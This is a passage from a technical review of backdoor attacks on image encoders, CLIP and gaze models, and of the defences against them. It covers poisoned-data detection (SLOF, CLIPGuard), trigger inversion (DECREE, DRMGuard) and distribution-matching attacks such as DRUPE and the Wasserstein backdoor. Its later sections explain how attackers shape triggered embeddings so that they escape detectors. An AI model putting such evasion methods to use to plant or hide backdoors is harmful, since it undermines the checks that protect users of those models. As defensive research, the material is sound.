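Beatrix did worse on pictures of clothing, with an AUC of 0.519, compared with 0.997 for the density-based method. Guo and colleagues think this is because the clothing network had 9,216 features, which gives about 42 million pairs to compare, rather than the roughly 8,000 pairs from the 128 features in their digit network. All these results come from the inventors of a competing method, so they are weaker evidence about Beatrix than an independent test would be.

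### How similar samples can still be outliers

The methods of Chen, Tran and Guo and their colleagues all begin by sorting samples by label. CLIP's training data consists of images with free-form captions, so there are no classes to sort by. (A gaze dataset has no classes either, but a defender could group photographs with nearly equal angles, and a fixed target would put the poisoned ones in the same group.)

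Huang and colleagues instead compare each image with its nearest neighbours in CLIP's embedding space. They trained CLIP on 2.3 million image–caption pairs, of which an attacker had poisoned 0.01% to 0.1%. To score an image, they draw a random batch of 2,048 pairs and find the image's k nearest neighbours among their embeddings, normally with k = 16. If d_k(q) is the distance from a point q to its k-th nearest neighbour, the simplified local outlier factor is

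SLOF(q) = (1/k) Σ d_k(q) / d_k(o)

where the sum is over the k neighbours o. A value near 1 means that q's surroundings are about as dense as its neighbours' surroundings. A much higher value means that q is in a sparse spot next to denser ones.

Poisoned images can be alike and still get a high SLOF. For example, suppose they are 0.1 apart and 1.0 away from the clean images, and every clean image has d_16 = 0.3. If the batch contains eight poisoned images, the 16 nearest neighbours of each are the other seven poisoned images and nine clean ones. Every poisoned image therefore has a d_16 of 1.0 and a SLOF of (7 × 1 + 9 × 3.33)/16, or about 2.3.

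Now suppose the batch contains 200 poisoned images. Each poisoned image's 16 nearest neighbours are all poisoned, every distance in the formula is 0.1, and the SLOF is exactly 1, so the cluster looks normal. If we raise k to 256, each neighbourhood again includes clean images (57 of them), and the SLOF rises to about 1.5.

The experiments showed the same pattern. With 10% of the data poisoned, a batch contains about 205 poisoned images, and SLOF's AUC rose from 0.630 with k = 16 to 0.9999 with k = 256. Huang and colleagues found that any k between 16 and 256 worked well when poisoning was rare.

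The made-up example doesn't explain why SLOF still had an AUC of 0.9987 with 5% of the data poisoned, when a batch has about 100 poisoned images, more than enough to fill a neighbourhood of 16. The distance d_16 alone did even better. The poisoned images must have been farther from one another than clean images usually were from their neighbours. They can share a region of the space and still be loosely packed, which is plausible for an attack that only has to bring images close enough to captions about the target (here, bananas). BadEncoder's objective pulls poisoned images more strongly, towards the embedding of a particular image.

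In the main tests, Huang and colleagues tried nine kinds of backdoor on two image encoders. SLOF's AUC ranged from 0.971 to 0.999 with ResNet-50 and from 0.715 to 0.977 with a vision transformer. The backdoor with the lowest AUC had a success rate of only 19%, but SLOF also reached only 0.884 on a backdoor that succeeded on 95.8% of images. On that backdoor, d_16 had an AUC of 0.997. Huang and colleagues suggest cleaning the data with ResNet-50 and then training any encoder on the rest.

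In a test of the whole procedure, removing the most suspicious 10% of the data, as ranked by a close relative of SLOF, and retraining CLIP cut the patch trigger's success rate from 100% to zero. Accuracy on clean images fell only from 17.0% to 16.2%. Both accuracies are low because 2.3 million pairs are few for CLIP. The highest remaining success rate was 15%, for an attack with three triggers and several targets. Scoring the data took about 15 minutes on four graphics processors, compared with 4 and 11 hours for two older methods.

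### Checking one image at a time

A defender who runs CLIP without access to its training data can still examine incoming images. Abdelnaby and Elmahallawy (2026) describe one method, CLIPGuard, in *Region-Level Black-Box Defense Against Stealthy Embedding-Space Backdoors in CLIP*. It needs only the embeddings that CLIP returns. It detects the trigger by comparing an image's embedding with those of altered copies of the same image, so it doesn't use the cluster.

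CLIPGuard divides the image into a grid and covers one cell at a time. If covering a small cell moves the embedding a long way, the cell may contain a trigger. A segmentation model then outlines the objects in the suspicious cells. CLIPGuard fills in each outlined region with plausible background and measures how far the embedding moves and how much the image's similarity to its best-matching captions drops. If a weighted sum of the two is above a threshold, it replaces the original with the filled-in version. It also stores the embeddings of the regions it removes so that it can recognise them again, the only step that relies on triggers resembling one another.

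Abdelnaby and Elmahallawy tested CLIPGuard on STL-10, a set of small photographs, and on ten categories of ImageNet. It reduced the average success rate of four older attacks from 98.4% to 3.2% on STL-10 and from 98.1% to 4.2% on ImageNet. Accuracy on clean images fell from 90.0% to 84.0% on STL-10 and from 58.3% to 54.7% on ImageNet. With an 8-by-8 grid, CLIPGuard took 0.16 seconds per image on STL-10 and 0.95 seconds on ImageNet, which would be slow for a system that has to respond immediately.

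Some details make these results less certain. The paper reports clean accuracy as both 52.37% and 58.37% in what appears to be the same ImageNet test with a physical trigger. The threshold for a suspicious cell depends on the dataset, so a defender would presumably need some images from it to choose a good value. Covering parts of an image also seems to work best against triggers in one place. A trigger that covers the entire image should be harder to remove this way, although CLIPGuard also did well against a semi-transparent overlay.

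Defenders can also train a detector in advance to recognize poisoned embeddings. *SABRE-FL* (Khan, Chandio and Anwar, 2025) does this for a server that combines contributions from many users who adapt CLIP together, some of whom may be attackers. It trains the detector on embeddings from a different dataset, and the server uses it to reject suspicious contributions without needing to see the users' images.

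### False alarms

Even an excellent detector produces mostly false alarms when poisoning is rare. For the patch trigger, a SLOF threshold that flagged 95% of the poisoned images also flagged 0.25% of the clean ones. If 0.01% of 2.3 million pairs are poisoned, that threshold produces about 220 correct detections and 5,750 false alarms, or about 26 false alarms per correct detection. A defender who deletes everything suspicious may not mind, since CLIP lost little accuracy without 10% of its data. But a defender who wants to know whether anyone attacked the dataset will have to look through thousands of harmless images.

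The spectral test has a similar drawback because it always removes a fixed number of samples. With a limit of 250 poisoned images per class, it removes 375 images from each of CIFAR-10's ten classes, or 3,750 in total, and at least 3,500 of them are clean. The network's accuracy on clean images stayed between about 92% and 93%.

Near-duplicates are a less obvious source of alarms. When Huang and colleagues applied their method to the original dataset without poisoning it, many of the highest-ranked images were useless, such as placeholders for deleted photographs. They also found 798 similar pictures of birthday cakes with identical captions. These made up about 0.03% of the data, so a batch of 2,048 would contain fewer than one on average. Like a rare poisoned image, each would look isolated because its batch would usually contain no others like it.

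The cakes may not have been a false alarm. Huang and colleagues found a pattern that pulled 92% of ImageNet test images towards the cakes' caption, and concluded that the cakes had probably created a backdoor by accident. As a check, they ran two similar searches for great white sharks, and the resulting patterns worked on only 45% and 13% of images. However, the cake search started from a picture of one of the cakes, while the shark searches started from random values, so the comparison is biased in favour of the cakes.

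Defenders could also mistake rare subgroups for poisoned samples. If 3% of the people in a gaze dataset wore dark glasses, their features might form a small group of their own, and a defender who judged groups by size would suspect them. We can learn little about such cases from the experiments because the subgroups in them were large. Chen and colleagues merged three digits, and Tran and colleagues merged cats and dogs into a class called "pets" and still removed all but at most six of the poisoned images.

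Retraining without the suspicious group is a better check than size, but it may also fail for a rare group, since the new network would have been trained on nothing like it. Even for the merged digits, the retrained network gave only 62% of the clean images left out of training their original label. Centroid analysis seems safer, because adding the features of dark glasses to other images shouldn't change the network's output for them. But Guo and colleagues automatically count DBSCAN's outliers as poisoned, so a person whose photographs fit no cluster would be flagged without centroid analysis. They report that there were usually very few such outliers.

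### What has to be in the set

All of these methods need at least one poisoned or triggered sample in the data they examine, and those that look for a group need enough of them. In the spectral calculation, a poisoned share of 0.01% displaced by 10 standard deviations adds only 0.01 to the variance. Adding 4.75, as in the 5% example, would require a displacement of about 218 standard deviations. For k-means, a poisoned share of 2.5% of a class was already too small.

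Local density detection can find a single poisoned image in a batch, but it works less well when the batch has too many poisoned images for the chosen neighbourhood size. It scores images from the training data, so it works only if that data includes the poisoned images. Beatrix and CLIPGuard can check one input at a time, but this helps only once somebody has used the trigger.

A defender who has only a finished encoder and some clean images has no cluster for these methods to find, however strong the backdoor is.

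## How can a defender test a model without knowing the trigger?

A defender who has only a finished model and some clean inputs can search for a trigger using trigger inversion, which looks for the smallest change to the inputs that makes the model behave as if it had a backdoor. Such a change exists for every model, because replacing every image with the same picture always gives the same output. The defender therefore has to consider the size of the change, which should be much smaller for a backdoored model than for a clean one.

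### Trying every label

For each label, Neural Cleanse, an inversion method for classifiers, searches for the smallest patch that makes the model assign that label to other images, then compares the patch sizes. If 42 of 43 traffic-sign labels need a patch of about 100 pixels and the other needs only 10, that label is probably an attacker's target. The other 42 labels serve as the baseline, so the defender doesn't need a clean model for comparison.

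A model with continuous outputs has no labels that a defender could try as targets and compare. A defender could instead train a classifier on top of a suspect encoder and test the classifier. Feng, Tao and colleagues (2023), in *Detecting Backdoors in Pre-trained Encoders*, tried this with an encoder whose target was a photograph of the house number "one". Neural Cleanse reports a backdoor when its anomaly score is above 2. The score was 2.18 for a classifier of house numbers, but only 1.23 for a classifier of everyday objects and 1.49 for one of traffic signs. The last two classifiers had no label that matched the attacker's target. The defender would therefore have to guess which task the attacker had in mind. When people use CLIP without further training, there is no classifier to test.

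### Letting the target move

The way around this is to require only that the outputs agree with one another. Write z_i for the model's output on the i-th altered input and y for a guess at the target. The earlier split of the mean squared error into two terms holds for any y, so

min over y of (1/N) Σ ‖z_i − y‖² = (1/N) Σ ‖z_i − z̄‖²

and the best guess is y = z̄, the average output. Minimising the variance of the outputs is therefore the same as searching for the trigger and the target together. When the search ends, z̄ is an estimate of the attacker's target. In the 2024 gaze experiments of Du and colleagues, it ended up close to the average of the real triggered outputs.

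The same idea works for classifiers if the defender can read their scores. Du and colleagues looked for a change to the input that made the scores agree. They detected seven of ten backdoored classifiers without checking each label in turn, and wrongly flagged none of ten clean ones.

### DECREE: a small patch that makes embeddings agree

Feng and colleagues built a method for encoders, DECREE, on this principle. It describes a trigger by a pattern t and a mask m, which has a number between 0 and 1 for each pixel. The altered image is

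x′ = (1 − m) · x + m · t

A pixel with m = 0 stays as it was, and one with m = 1 takes its color from the pattern. (The published formula uses m for the part of the image that is kept, but the version here fits the next step better.) DECREE puts the same pattern and mask on a batch of images and adjusts them to solve

minimise ‖m‖₁, subject to average pairwise cosine similarity > 0.99

where ‖m‖₁ is the sum of the mask's values, or roughly the number of pixels replaced.

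A small patch that gives all images similar embeddings should be easy to find in a backdoored encoder, because the attacker's trigger is already such a patch. Adding that trigger to 1,024 images raised the average similarity of their embeddings from 0.24 to 0.99 in a backdoored encoder, but only from 0.22 to 0.29 in a clean one. In an example from Tao and colleagues, DECREE found a trigger of size 13.55 for an encoder attacked with BadEncoder and one of size 168.82, more than 12 times as large, for a clean encoder. The smaller trigger looked like the attacker's but was in a different part of the image, which doesn't affect detection because only the size is used.

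DECREE divides ‖m‖₁ by the largest norm an input image can have and reports a backdoor if the result is below 0.1. For a color image of 32 by 32 pixels, the largest norm is 3 × 1,024 = 3,072, so the limit is about 307. Because the mask has only one value per pixel, a patch could replace 30% of the image before reaching the limit. Feng and colleagues think an attacker wouldn't use a trigger covering more than 20%, because people would notice it.

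In tests, DECREE found 330 of 333 backdoored encoders and wrongly flagged two of 111 clean ones. The three it missed were versions of CLIP backdoored with captions as targets. Such an attack uses many captions for the same thing, so the triggered embeddings are less tightly packed. DECREE took 15 to 20 seconds per encoder. It still separated clean from backdoored encoders when the defender's images came from a different dataset than the encoder's training images.

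However, these encoders were relatively easy to detect. Feng and colleagues included encoders attacked with a reference image only if the attack succeeded at least 99% of the time. DECREE missed two other attacks: SSLBackdoor, which succeeded less than 10% of the time, and CTRL, whose trigger covers the entire image. The encoders backdoored by these two attacks both had a relative size of about 0.23.

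Feng and colleagues also tested an attacker who knows about DECREE and adds a term to the training objective to push triggered embeddings apart. The table shows averages over ten encoders for each weight on this term.

| Weight on spreading | Attack success rate | Relative size of the trigger found | Accuracy on clean images |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 99.7% | 0.056 | 76.2% |
| 0.5 | 93.6% | 0.084 | 73.0% |
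| 1 | 69.9% | 0.140 | 72.5% |
| 2 | 31.0% | 0.276 | 72.1% |

The average trigger size passes the limit of 0.1 somewhere between weights of 0.5 and 1, so an attacker who avoids detection this way loses a good part of the success rate. We would expect this from the inequality for embeddings, since pushing the embeddings apart eventually pushes them away from the target too. But the experiment tried only one, fairly crude way of spreading them, and DRUPE, the attack by Tao and colleagues, evades DECREE.

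### DRMGuard: a generator for regression models

For regression models, Du and colleagues proposed DRMGuard in 2024. Instead of a single patch, it trains a small neural network G that takes a clean image and returns an altered one. G can add a different change to each image, so it can imitate triggers that vary from image to image. Training minimises

λ₁ · V + (1/N) Σ ‖x′_i − x_i‖₁ + λ₂ · R

x′_i is the altered version of the clean image x_i, and V is the variance of the model's outputs on the altered images, averaged over the output components. The middle term keeps the changes small. R is the ratio of angle variance from earlier, calculated with the altered images in place of real triggered ones. The weights λ₁ and λ₂ balance the terms.

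The simplest version of this, with x′ = G(x), failed when Du and colleagues tried it on a gaze model with a red square as its trigger. G altered the eyes instead of reproducing the square. If the eyes are obscured, a gaze estimator will probably give similar outputs for different people, whether or not it has a backdoor. The search had found an ordinary adversarial perturbation, a small change to the input that can mislead even a model with no backdoor.

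To prevent this, DRMGuard measures how strongly each pixel affects the output and makes a map T of these values, scaled to lie between 0 and 1. It then mixes the original image back in:

x′ = (1 − T) · G(x) + T · x

The eyes have high values in T and stay mostly unchanged, so G must also search outside the eyes for a trigger. In a test without this step, DRMGuard flagged all ten clean models as backdoored.

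The decision rule again depends on size. DRMGuard reports a backdoor if

(1/N) Σ ‖x′_i − x_i‖₁ < 0.03 · ‖x̂‖₁

where x̂ is the defender's clean image with the largest norm.

Du and colleagues tested the method on gaze and head-pose estimation, using two datasets for each task. The defender had a clean tenth of each dataset. For each dataset, the table gives the results for ten models backdoored with WaNet, the image-warping attack, and ten clean models.

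| Dataset | Task | Backdoored models found | Clean models flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| MPIIFaceGaze | Gaze | 10 of 10 | 1 of 10 |
| ColumbiaGaze | Gaze | 8 of 10 | 4 of 10 |
| Biwi Kinect | Head pose | 10 of 10 | 0 of 10 |
| Pandora | Head pose | 7 of 10 | 0 of 10 |

Overall accuracy was 87.5%, but on ColumbiaGaze it was only 70%, not far above the 50% that guessing would give. On MPIIFaceGaze, DRMGuard also detected every model that was backdoored with BadNets, Clean Label or the input-aware attack.

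### Why adapted classifier defences did worse

Du and colleagues compared DRMGuard with four defences designed for classifiers. Two of them, Neural Cleanse and FeatureRE, detect backdoors by inversion, and FeatureRE also uses the model's hidden features. Du and colleagues adapted these two by letting the search choose the target. The AUCs below show how well each method separated backdoored models from clean ones on MPIIFaceGaze.

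| Defence | BadNets | Input-aware | WaNet | Clean Label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neural Cleanse | 0.270 | 0.300 | 0.940 | 0.005 |
| FeatureRE | 0.730 | 0.560 | 0.560 | 0.545 |
| DRMGuard | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 |

Neural Cleanse scored an AUC of 0.005 on Clean Label, which is worse than guessing, because it almost always found a smaller trigger in the clean model than in the backdoored one. It searches for a free target, which is nearly the same as minimising the variance as DRMGuard does, so the difference in results must come from DRMGuard's other parts. When Du and colleagues removed one of these, the angle term R, the search could no longer make the outputs agree, and DRMGuard flagged every model, clean or not. Unlike Neural Cleanse, FeatureRE uses the model's features, but it looks for a few neurons that carry the backdoor, which suits classifiers better than regression models.

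The remaining two defences, fine-pruning and ANP, try to repair a model by removing suspicious neurons. DRMGuard instead trains the model further on clean images and on G's altered images, both with the correct answers. Before any repair, a model attacked with WaNet was wrong by 15.9° on average when the trigger was present. DRMGuard reduced this error to 3.3°, compared with 13.1° after ANP and 16.8° after fine-pruning. But further training on the clean images alone reduced the error to 4.3°, so reconstructing the trigger improved the repair by only about 1°.

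### A larger test on gaze models

In *SecureGaze*, Du and colleagues applied nearly the same method to 200 backdoored and 40 clean gaze models, covering five attacks and two datasets. It detected 199 of the backdoored models and wrongly flagged five of the clean ones. It also correctly classified all 20 backdoored and 20 clean models for each of three more datasets, a third gaze dataset and the two head-pose datasets.

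The head-pose results include Pandora, where DRMGuard had missed three in ten backdoored models. Part of the improvement may be due to the threshold, which Du and colleagues raised from 0.03 to 0.05 for head pose. A higher threshold catches more backdoored models but can also flag clean ones, which had not happened on Pandora before.

The search took about 12 minutes per model on a desktop computer with a good graphics card, and the repair took less than two. A defender needs to do this only once, before using the model, so it doesn't slow down the gaze estimates. After Du and colleagues repaired the model that white tape could fool, its readings with the tape on formed four groups, one for each corner of the monitor.

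### How small is suspicious?

A defender testing a classifier can learn what a normal trigger size is from the other labels. DECREE and DRMGuard produce only one size per model, so the defender has to get the normal range from elsewhere. For SecureGaze, Du and colleagues trained ten clean models, calculated the mean and standard deviation of their trigger sizes, and set the threshold two standard deviations below the mean. A defender who downloaded a model because they couldn't afford to train one can't easily repeat this for a new task.

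If the sizes for clean models followed a bell curve, about 2.3% of clean models would be below the threshold. In the experiments, 15% were below it on one dataset and 10% on the other. These rates are imprecise because each is based on only 20 clean models, but ten models are also very few for estimating the edge of the normal range. The 2024 results suggest that the threshold was at least part of the problem. On MPIIFaceGaze, DRMGuard had an AUC of 1, so every backdoored model needed a smaller change than every clean one. It still flagged a clean model, so a lower threshold would have separated the two groups perfectly.

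A smaller clean dataset can also cause more false alarms. When Du and colleagues reduced theirs from 15% of MPIIFaceGaze to 10% and then 5%, false alarms among ten clean models rose from zero to one and then two. A small change that makes the outputs agree is easier to find for a few images than for many. This might also explain some of the four false alarms on ColumbiaGaze, where a tenth of the dataset is about 590 photographs, compared with 4,500 for MPIIFaceGaze.

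DECREE seems to need fewer images, since it found a trigger of about the same size with 50 images as with 1,000. But Feng and colleagues appear to have measured this on backdoored encoders, which have a small trigger however many images are used. With so few images, the greater risk is that a clean encoder will also seem to have a small trigger.

DRMGuard can also report a backdoor when its search hasn't made the outputs agree, a weakness DECREE mostly avoids. DECREE measures the trigger only after the embeddings agree. DRMGuard's search rewards agreement but doesn't require it, and its rule considers only the size of the change, so a tiny change that leaves the outputs different still counts as a backdoor. This is why DRMGuard flagged every model when it had no angle term.

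Du and colleagues' explanation of SecureGaze's remaining errors doesn't fit this rule. They write that the search missed a backdoored model because it put small changes ahead of matching outputs, and that it flagged clean models because it neglected the size of the changes. But favouring small changes should cause false alarms, and neglecting size should cause misses. Whatever the cause, a defender could avoid some errors by checking that the outputs agree before looking at the size of the change.

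### Attackers who know the method

An attacker can target the angle term directly. The penalty on steady angles described earlier made WaNet much less precise but didn't help it avoid detection by DRMGuard, whose accuracy stayed at 95%.

In *SecureGaze*, Du and colleagues gave the penalty 50 times as much weight, and detection accuracy fell from 92.5% to 67.5%. If SecureGaze flagged the same three clean models as before, it found only 10 of the 20 backdoored models. The attack error rose to 10.8°, at which point Du and colleagues consider the attack ineffective. They are probably right for an attacker who needs the reading to be straight ahead. But the triggered readings were still 12.8° away from where people were looking, so the backdoor could have done damage if the attacker only wanted wrong answers.

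### What if there is no single target?

All these searches assume that one change can bring many inputs to the same output. This can still hold when a model has two backdoors, because each trigger produces a cluster and the search has to find only one of them. Du and colleagues put two warping triggers, each with its own target, into each of ten gaze models, and DRMGuard detected the backdoors in all ten models.

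A trigger is harder to reconstruct when its effect depends on the input. In *Follow My Eyes*, Romero, Ali and colleagues (2026) attacked models that predict how a person's eyes move while looking for an object in a picture. In one attack, the trigger made the model predict a search for a knife instead of, say, a fork. In the other, the model predicted the right search but with extra pauses. In both attacks, the predicted path depended on the picture, so there was no fixed target. SecureGaze couldn't reconstruct the trigger for either one.

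Romero and colleagues think this is probably because the models take both a picture and a text, so the search has far more possibilities to cover. The varied outputs could be another reason, since a search for low variance can't detect a trigger that leaves the outputs about as varied as before. Testing SecureGaze on the same models with one fixed path as the target would help separate the two explanations.

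Defences that don't look for a trigger also had trouble. Fine-pruning reduced the knife attack's success rate from 55–61% to 0.4–17%, depending on the trigger, but it also reduced the share of clean searches in which the models found the right object from 81–84% to 67–69%. Three other retraining methods preserved more accuracy but left the attack's success rate at 40–56%.

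## Can an attacker who controls training make triggered outputs look clean?

An attacker who trains the model can train it to be accurate, to respond to the trigger, and to give triggered outputs the same distribution as clean ones. The last of these is called distribution matching. Researchers first tried it on the hidden features of classifiers, in response to the 2018 methods that look for clusters of poisoned samples.

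### Training against a detector

Tan and Shokri (2019), in *Bypassing Backdoor Detection Algorithms in Deep Learning*, trained two networks against each other. The first was the backdoored classifier. The second, called the discriminator, received the classifier's hidden features for an image and guessed whether the image had the trigger. The classifier's training minimised

L_class − λ · L_disc

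where L_class is the classifier's own error on clean and triggered images, L_disc is the discriminator's error, and λ sets the balance. Because of the minus sign, the classifier does better when the discriminator does worse. If the discriminator ends up guessing, it can find no difference between the two groups of features.

Tan and Shokri tested this with two types of network on CIFAR-10 and on traffic signs. When they trained the networks normally, the spectral test left at most 2.4% of the poisoned images in the data, and retraining on the remaining data cut the attack's success rate to 1.5% or less. When they trained with the discriminator, the test left between 47% and 69% of the poisoned images, and the attack's success rate after retraining was 90% to 97%. Activation clustering also failed, and the attack still succeeded 74% to 96% of the time after retraining.

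On the traffic signs, the spectral test did worse than random selection. The attacker had poisoned 46% of the target class, and the test removes 1.5 times that share, or 69% of the class. Removing 69% at random would have left about 31% of the poisoned images, but the test left 68.5% with one network and 54.4% with the other. The poisoned images must therefore generally have had lower suspicion scores than the clean ones. A tight cluster near the class average would have this effect, as in the earlier calculation. The training may have removed the cluster's displacement but left much of its concentration, though Tan and Shokri didn't measure either.

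The results also depend on the defender examining the data with the attacker's network. A defender who has the data could train a new network on it, and the attacker would have no control over that network's features. Both tests worked well on the normally trained networks in the comparison, which were of this kind. This distribution matching therefore hides a backdoor in a finished model better than it hides poisoned samples in a dataset.

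### Comparing two clouds one line at a time

A discriminator is an extra network that can be hard to train. *Backdoor Attack with Imperceptible Input and Latent Modification* (Doan, Lao and Li, 2021) replaces it with a directly calculated distance. This attack is the Wasserstein backdoor, labelled WB in the earlier measurements.

The Wasserstein distance suits this purpose because it shrinks steadily as two separate clouds approach each other. Some other measures stay at their maximum until the clouds overlap, so training can't use them to tell which direction brings the clouds closer. However, computing the Wasserstein distance requires finding the best matching between the points in the two clouds, which is slow in hundreds of dimensions but only takes sorting when the points lie on a line.

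The sliced Wasserstein distance makes use of this shortcut. It projects both clouds onto many lines, compares the sorted projections on each line, and averages the results:

SW = √( (1/S) Σ_s (1/N) Σ_i (c_{s,i} − t_{s,i})² )

S is the number of lines and N is the number of points in each cloud. On line s, c_{s,i} is the i-th smallest projection of the clean points and t_{s,i} is the i-th smallest projection of the triggered ones. *An Introduction to Sliced Optimal Transport* (Nguyen, 2025) traces the idea to a 2011 paper on computer graphics and lists backdoor attacks among its current uses.

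To illustrate the calculation, suppose three clean gaze readings, written as (yaw, pitch), are (−10°, 4°), (0°, −4°) and (10°, 0°), and three triggered ones are (29°, 1°), (30°, 0°) and (31°, −1°). We use only two lines, the yaw axis and the pitch axis.

| Line | Clean, sorted | Triggered, sorted | Average squared gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yaw | −10, 0, 10 | 29, 30, 31 | 954 |
| Pitch | −4, 0, 4 | −1, 0, 1 | 6 |

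The average of 954 and 6 is 480, so the distance is √480, or about 21.9°. If we move all three triggered readings 30° to the left, the yaw gap falls to 54 and its average with 6 to 30, so the distance falls to √30, or about 5.5°. The distance shrinks by three quarters, but the triggered readings are as close together as before.

Two lines are too few for real use. The readings (−10°, −4°), (0°, 0°) and (10°, 4°) have the same sorted projections as the clean ones on both axes, so the calculated distance would be zero even though the two clouds differ. A distance of zero guarantees identical distributions only if the calculation covers every direction.

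In practice, people usually pick 1,000 to 10,000 directions at random. Doan and colleagues instead used the directions along which the classifier computes its label scores, one per label. These directions separate the categories well, and the estimates varied less from sample to sample. But ten directions in a space of 512 dimensions can miss differences, just as the two axes did. They state a theorem that their version is still a valid distance, but a valid distance in the usual sense would never miss a difference entirely, so the theorem can't be true in general without further assumptions about the features.

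The Wasserstein backdoor also learns its trigger together with the classifier. The trigger is a faint noise that differs from image to image. According to *Understanding Impacts of Task Similarity on Backdoor Attack and Detection* (2022), the attack matched the features to get past defences such as activation clustering.

### Why the cluster survives

For two bell-shaped distributions on a line, the squared Wasserstein distance has two parts:

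W² = (difference between averages)² + (difference between standard deviations)²

Suppose the clean outputs have a standard deviation of 1, while the triggered outputs have a standard deviation of 0.1 and a mean 12 away from the clean mean. Then W² = 144 + 0.81, and the distance is 12.03. The difference in means accounts for more than 99% of W². If training removes that difference, the distance falls to 0.9, a reduction of over 92%, even though the triggered outputs are as tightly clustered as before.

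Spreading the outputs during training could in principle remove the remaining 0.9, but it would also make the attack less precise, because the attack objective pulls every triggered output towards the same place. The total can therefore stop improving while the cluster is still tight.

Tao and colleagues adapted both earlier attacks to encoders, and the results fit this explanation. WB removed most of the displacement but left the average pairwise similarity at 0.96. Tan and Shokri's method, tested on one encoder, had a relative distance of 2.67 and a pairwise similarity of 0.98, compared with 0.31 for clean images.

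The one-line example also suggests caution about small distances, because a perfectly tight cluster in the middle of the clean cloud is only one standard deviation away by this measure. A relative distance below 1 shows that an attack has avoided displacement, but we need the pairwise similarity to know whether it has also avoided concentration.

### What DRUPE's objective is for

Tao and colleagues designed the DRUPE attack to address displacement and concentration as separate problems. Like BadEncoder, it starts from a clean encoder and a few reference images.

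DRUPE minimises the sliced Wasserstein distance between triggered and clean embeddings to reduce displacement. Minimising this distance alone can shrink all the embeddings without hiding the triggered ones. In the gaze example, halving every number would halve the distance from 21.9° to about 11°, but the triggered readings would be just as easy to pick out. When Tao and colleagues minimised the distance directly, the clean embeddings crowded together, which also makes an encoder less useful.

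DRUPE therefore divides the distance by the spread of the clean embeddings, which it estimates by placing a smooth bump on each one and adding up the bumps. If both clouds shrink by half, the ratio doesn't change. Tao and colleagues write that dividing by the spread keeps the clean spread the same, but it only removes the benefit of shrinking everything together. DRUPE also keeps BadEncoder's term for clean images, which couldn't have prevented the shrinking by itself because it uses cosine similarity.

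The terms for concentration change what the triggered images aim at. BadEncoder's references act as a single target, whereas DRUPE draws each triggered image to whichever reference is nearest. If u is a triggered embedding and r_1, …, r_k are the reference embeddings, all of length 1, the difference is between

(1/k) Σ u · r_j  and  max_j u · r_j

With the maximum, an embedding can get a perfect score by matching any one reference, so different images can match different references. DRUPE also makes many altered copies of each reference to cover more of the target category. It keeps the copies close to where the clean encoder puts them and moves copies of different references apart. A final term pushes the triggered embeddings away from one another so they don't gather in a few small groups.

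When Tao and colleagues replaced these terms with BadEncoder's and kept the distance term, the pairwise similarity rose from 0.34–0.38 to 0.98–0.99, but the success rate hardly changed in any of the three tests. In the earlier experiment by Feng and colleagues, spreading the embeddings greatly reduced the attack's success rate because the attack had only one target region. DRUPE allows the embeddings to spread to other parts of the target category.

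Because the triggered embeddings have an average pairwise similarity of 0.39, the inequality for embeddings limits their average cosine with any single direction to √0.39, or about 0.62. The attacker still targets a fixed label, but that label no longer corresponds to a fixed point in the embedding space.

### Results on nine combinations

Tao and colleagues compared the attacks on the nine combinations of encoder and classification task described earlier. The table gives the averages.

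| | BadEncoder | WB | DRUPE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attack success rate | 99.01% | 95.44% | 97.65% |
| Pairwise similarity, triggered images | 0.96 | 0.96 | 0.39 |
| Pairwise similarity, clean images | 0.33 | 0.30 | 0.31 |
| Relative distance | 12.27 | 2.17 | 0.77 |
| Accuracy on clean images | 81.31% | 80.20% | 80.52% |

If we scale the embeddings to length 1, a similarity of 0.39 means a total variance of 0.61, compared with 0.69 for DRUPE's clean embeddings. The triggered embeddings therefore have almost nine tenths of the clean variance. The attack succeeds only 1.4 percentage points less often than BadEncoder.

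Triggered and clean images had the closest similarity scores in the encoders trained on STL-10, at 0.36 to 0.37 for triggered images and 0.35 to 0.36 for clean ones. In the larger encoders trained on ImageNet, triggered images were still noticeably more alike, at 0.42 to 0.46 compared with 0.34 to 0.35 for clean ones.

The accuracies in the table are all higher than the 76.18% for clean encoders. Most of the difference comes from the house-number task, on which clean encoders did poorly and any further training seems to have helped, so the higher accuracies don't mean that backdoors improve a model.

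The attack was less successful in some other tests. Its success rate was 84% with a more recent training method and a vision transformer. It fell to 68% when all three reference images were unusual examples of their category.

### The tests that catch displacement and concentration

Tao and colleagues then tried two detectors. Beatrix checks individual images for unusual combinations of feature values, while DECREE searches for a small patch that makes many embeddings similar. The table shows how many of 1,000 triggered images Beatrix flagged, using encoders trained on CIFAR-10 and STL-10. It also shows how many of ten backdoored encoders DECREE found.

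| Attack | Beatrix, CIFAR-10 | Beatrix, STL-10 | DECREE |
|---|---|---|---|
| BadEncoder | 987 | 992 | 10 |
| WB | 121 | 61 | 10 |
| Tan and Shokri's method | 0 | 55 | 10 |
| DRUPE | 80 | 35 | 0 |

Beatrix also flagged between 42 and 57 of 1,000 clean images in each test, so it could barely distinguish DRUPE's triggered images from clean ones. It did little better on WB and Tan and Shokri's method. These two attacks had already removed most of the displacement, and Beatrix couldn't use the concentration that remained because it scores each image separately. In one test it flagged 52 of the clean images and none of the triggered images from Tan and Shokri's method, so the triggered images looked more ordinary than the clean ones, as they had in the spectral test on traffic signs.

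DECREE looks for concentration. It detected every backdoored encoder except DRUPE's ten, and it flagged no clean ones. But ten is a small sample, and all ten used the same dataset and target. If DECREE could detect a quarter of DRUPE's encoders in general, it would still miss every encoder in a sample of ten about 6% of the time.

Tao and colleagues also extended DECREE to search for patches that displace the embeddings. This version still found none of DRUPE's ten encoders.

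### CLIP, and a limit on any match

On CLIP, hiding the backdoor reduced performance more. With the caption for a truck as the target, DRUPE succeeded on 91.37% of triggered images, compared with 99.53% for BadEncoder. Accuracy on clean images was 90.26%, compared with 92.08%. But the pairwise similarity of triggered images fell from 0.89 to 0.73, just below the 0.75 for clean images, and the relative distance fell from 12.57 to 1.28. DECREE detected the version of CLIP attacked with BadEncoder but not the version attacked with DRUPE.

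The triggered embeddings can spread out even though the target caption is a single vector. CLIP only picks the closest of ten captions, so an image can be labelled as a truck without being very close to the truck caption.

The same example shows that no working attack can match the clean distribution exactly. If triggered and clean embeddings had the same distribution, CLIP would give each label to the same share of both groups. About a tenth of the clean test images show trucks, so CLIP should label roughly a tenth of them as trucks. It labeled 91% of the triggered images as trucks. DRUPE's embeddings may look clean by their average similarity and distance, but anyone who saw enough triggered images and knew which labels to compare could tell the two groups apart.

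### When users retrain the encoder

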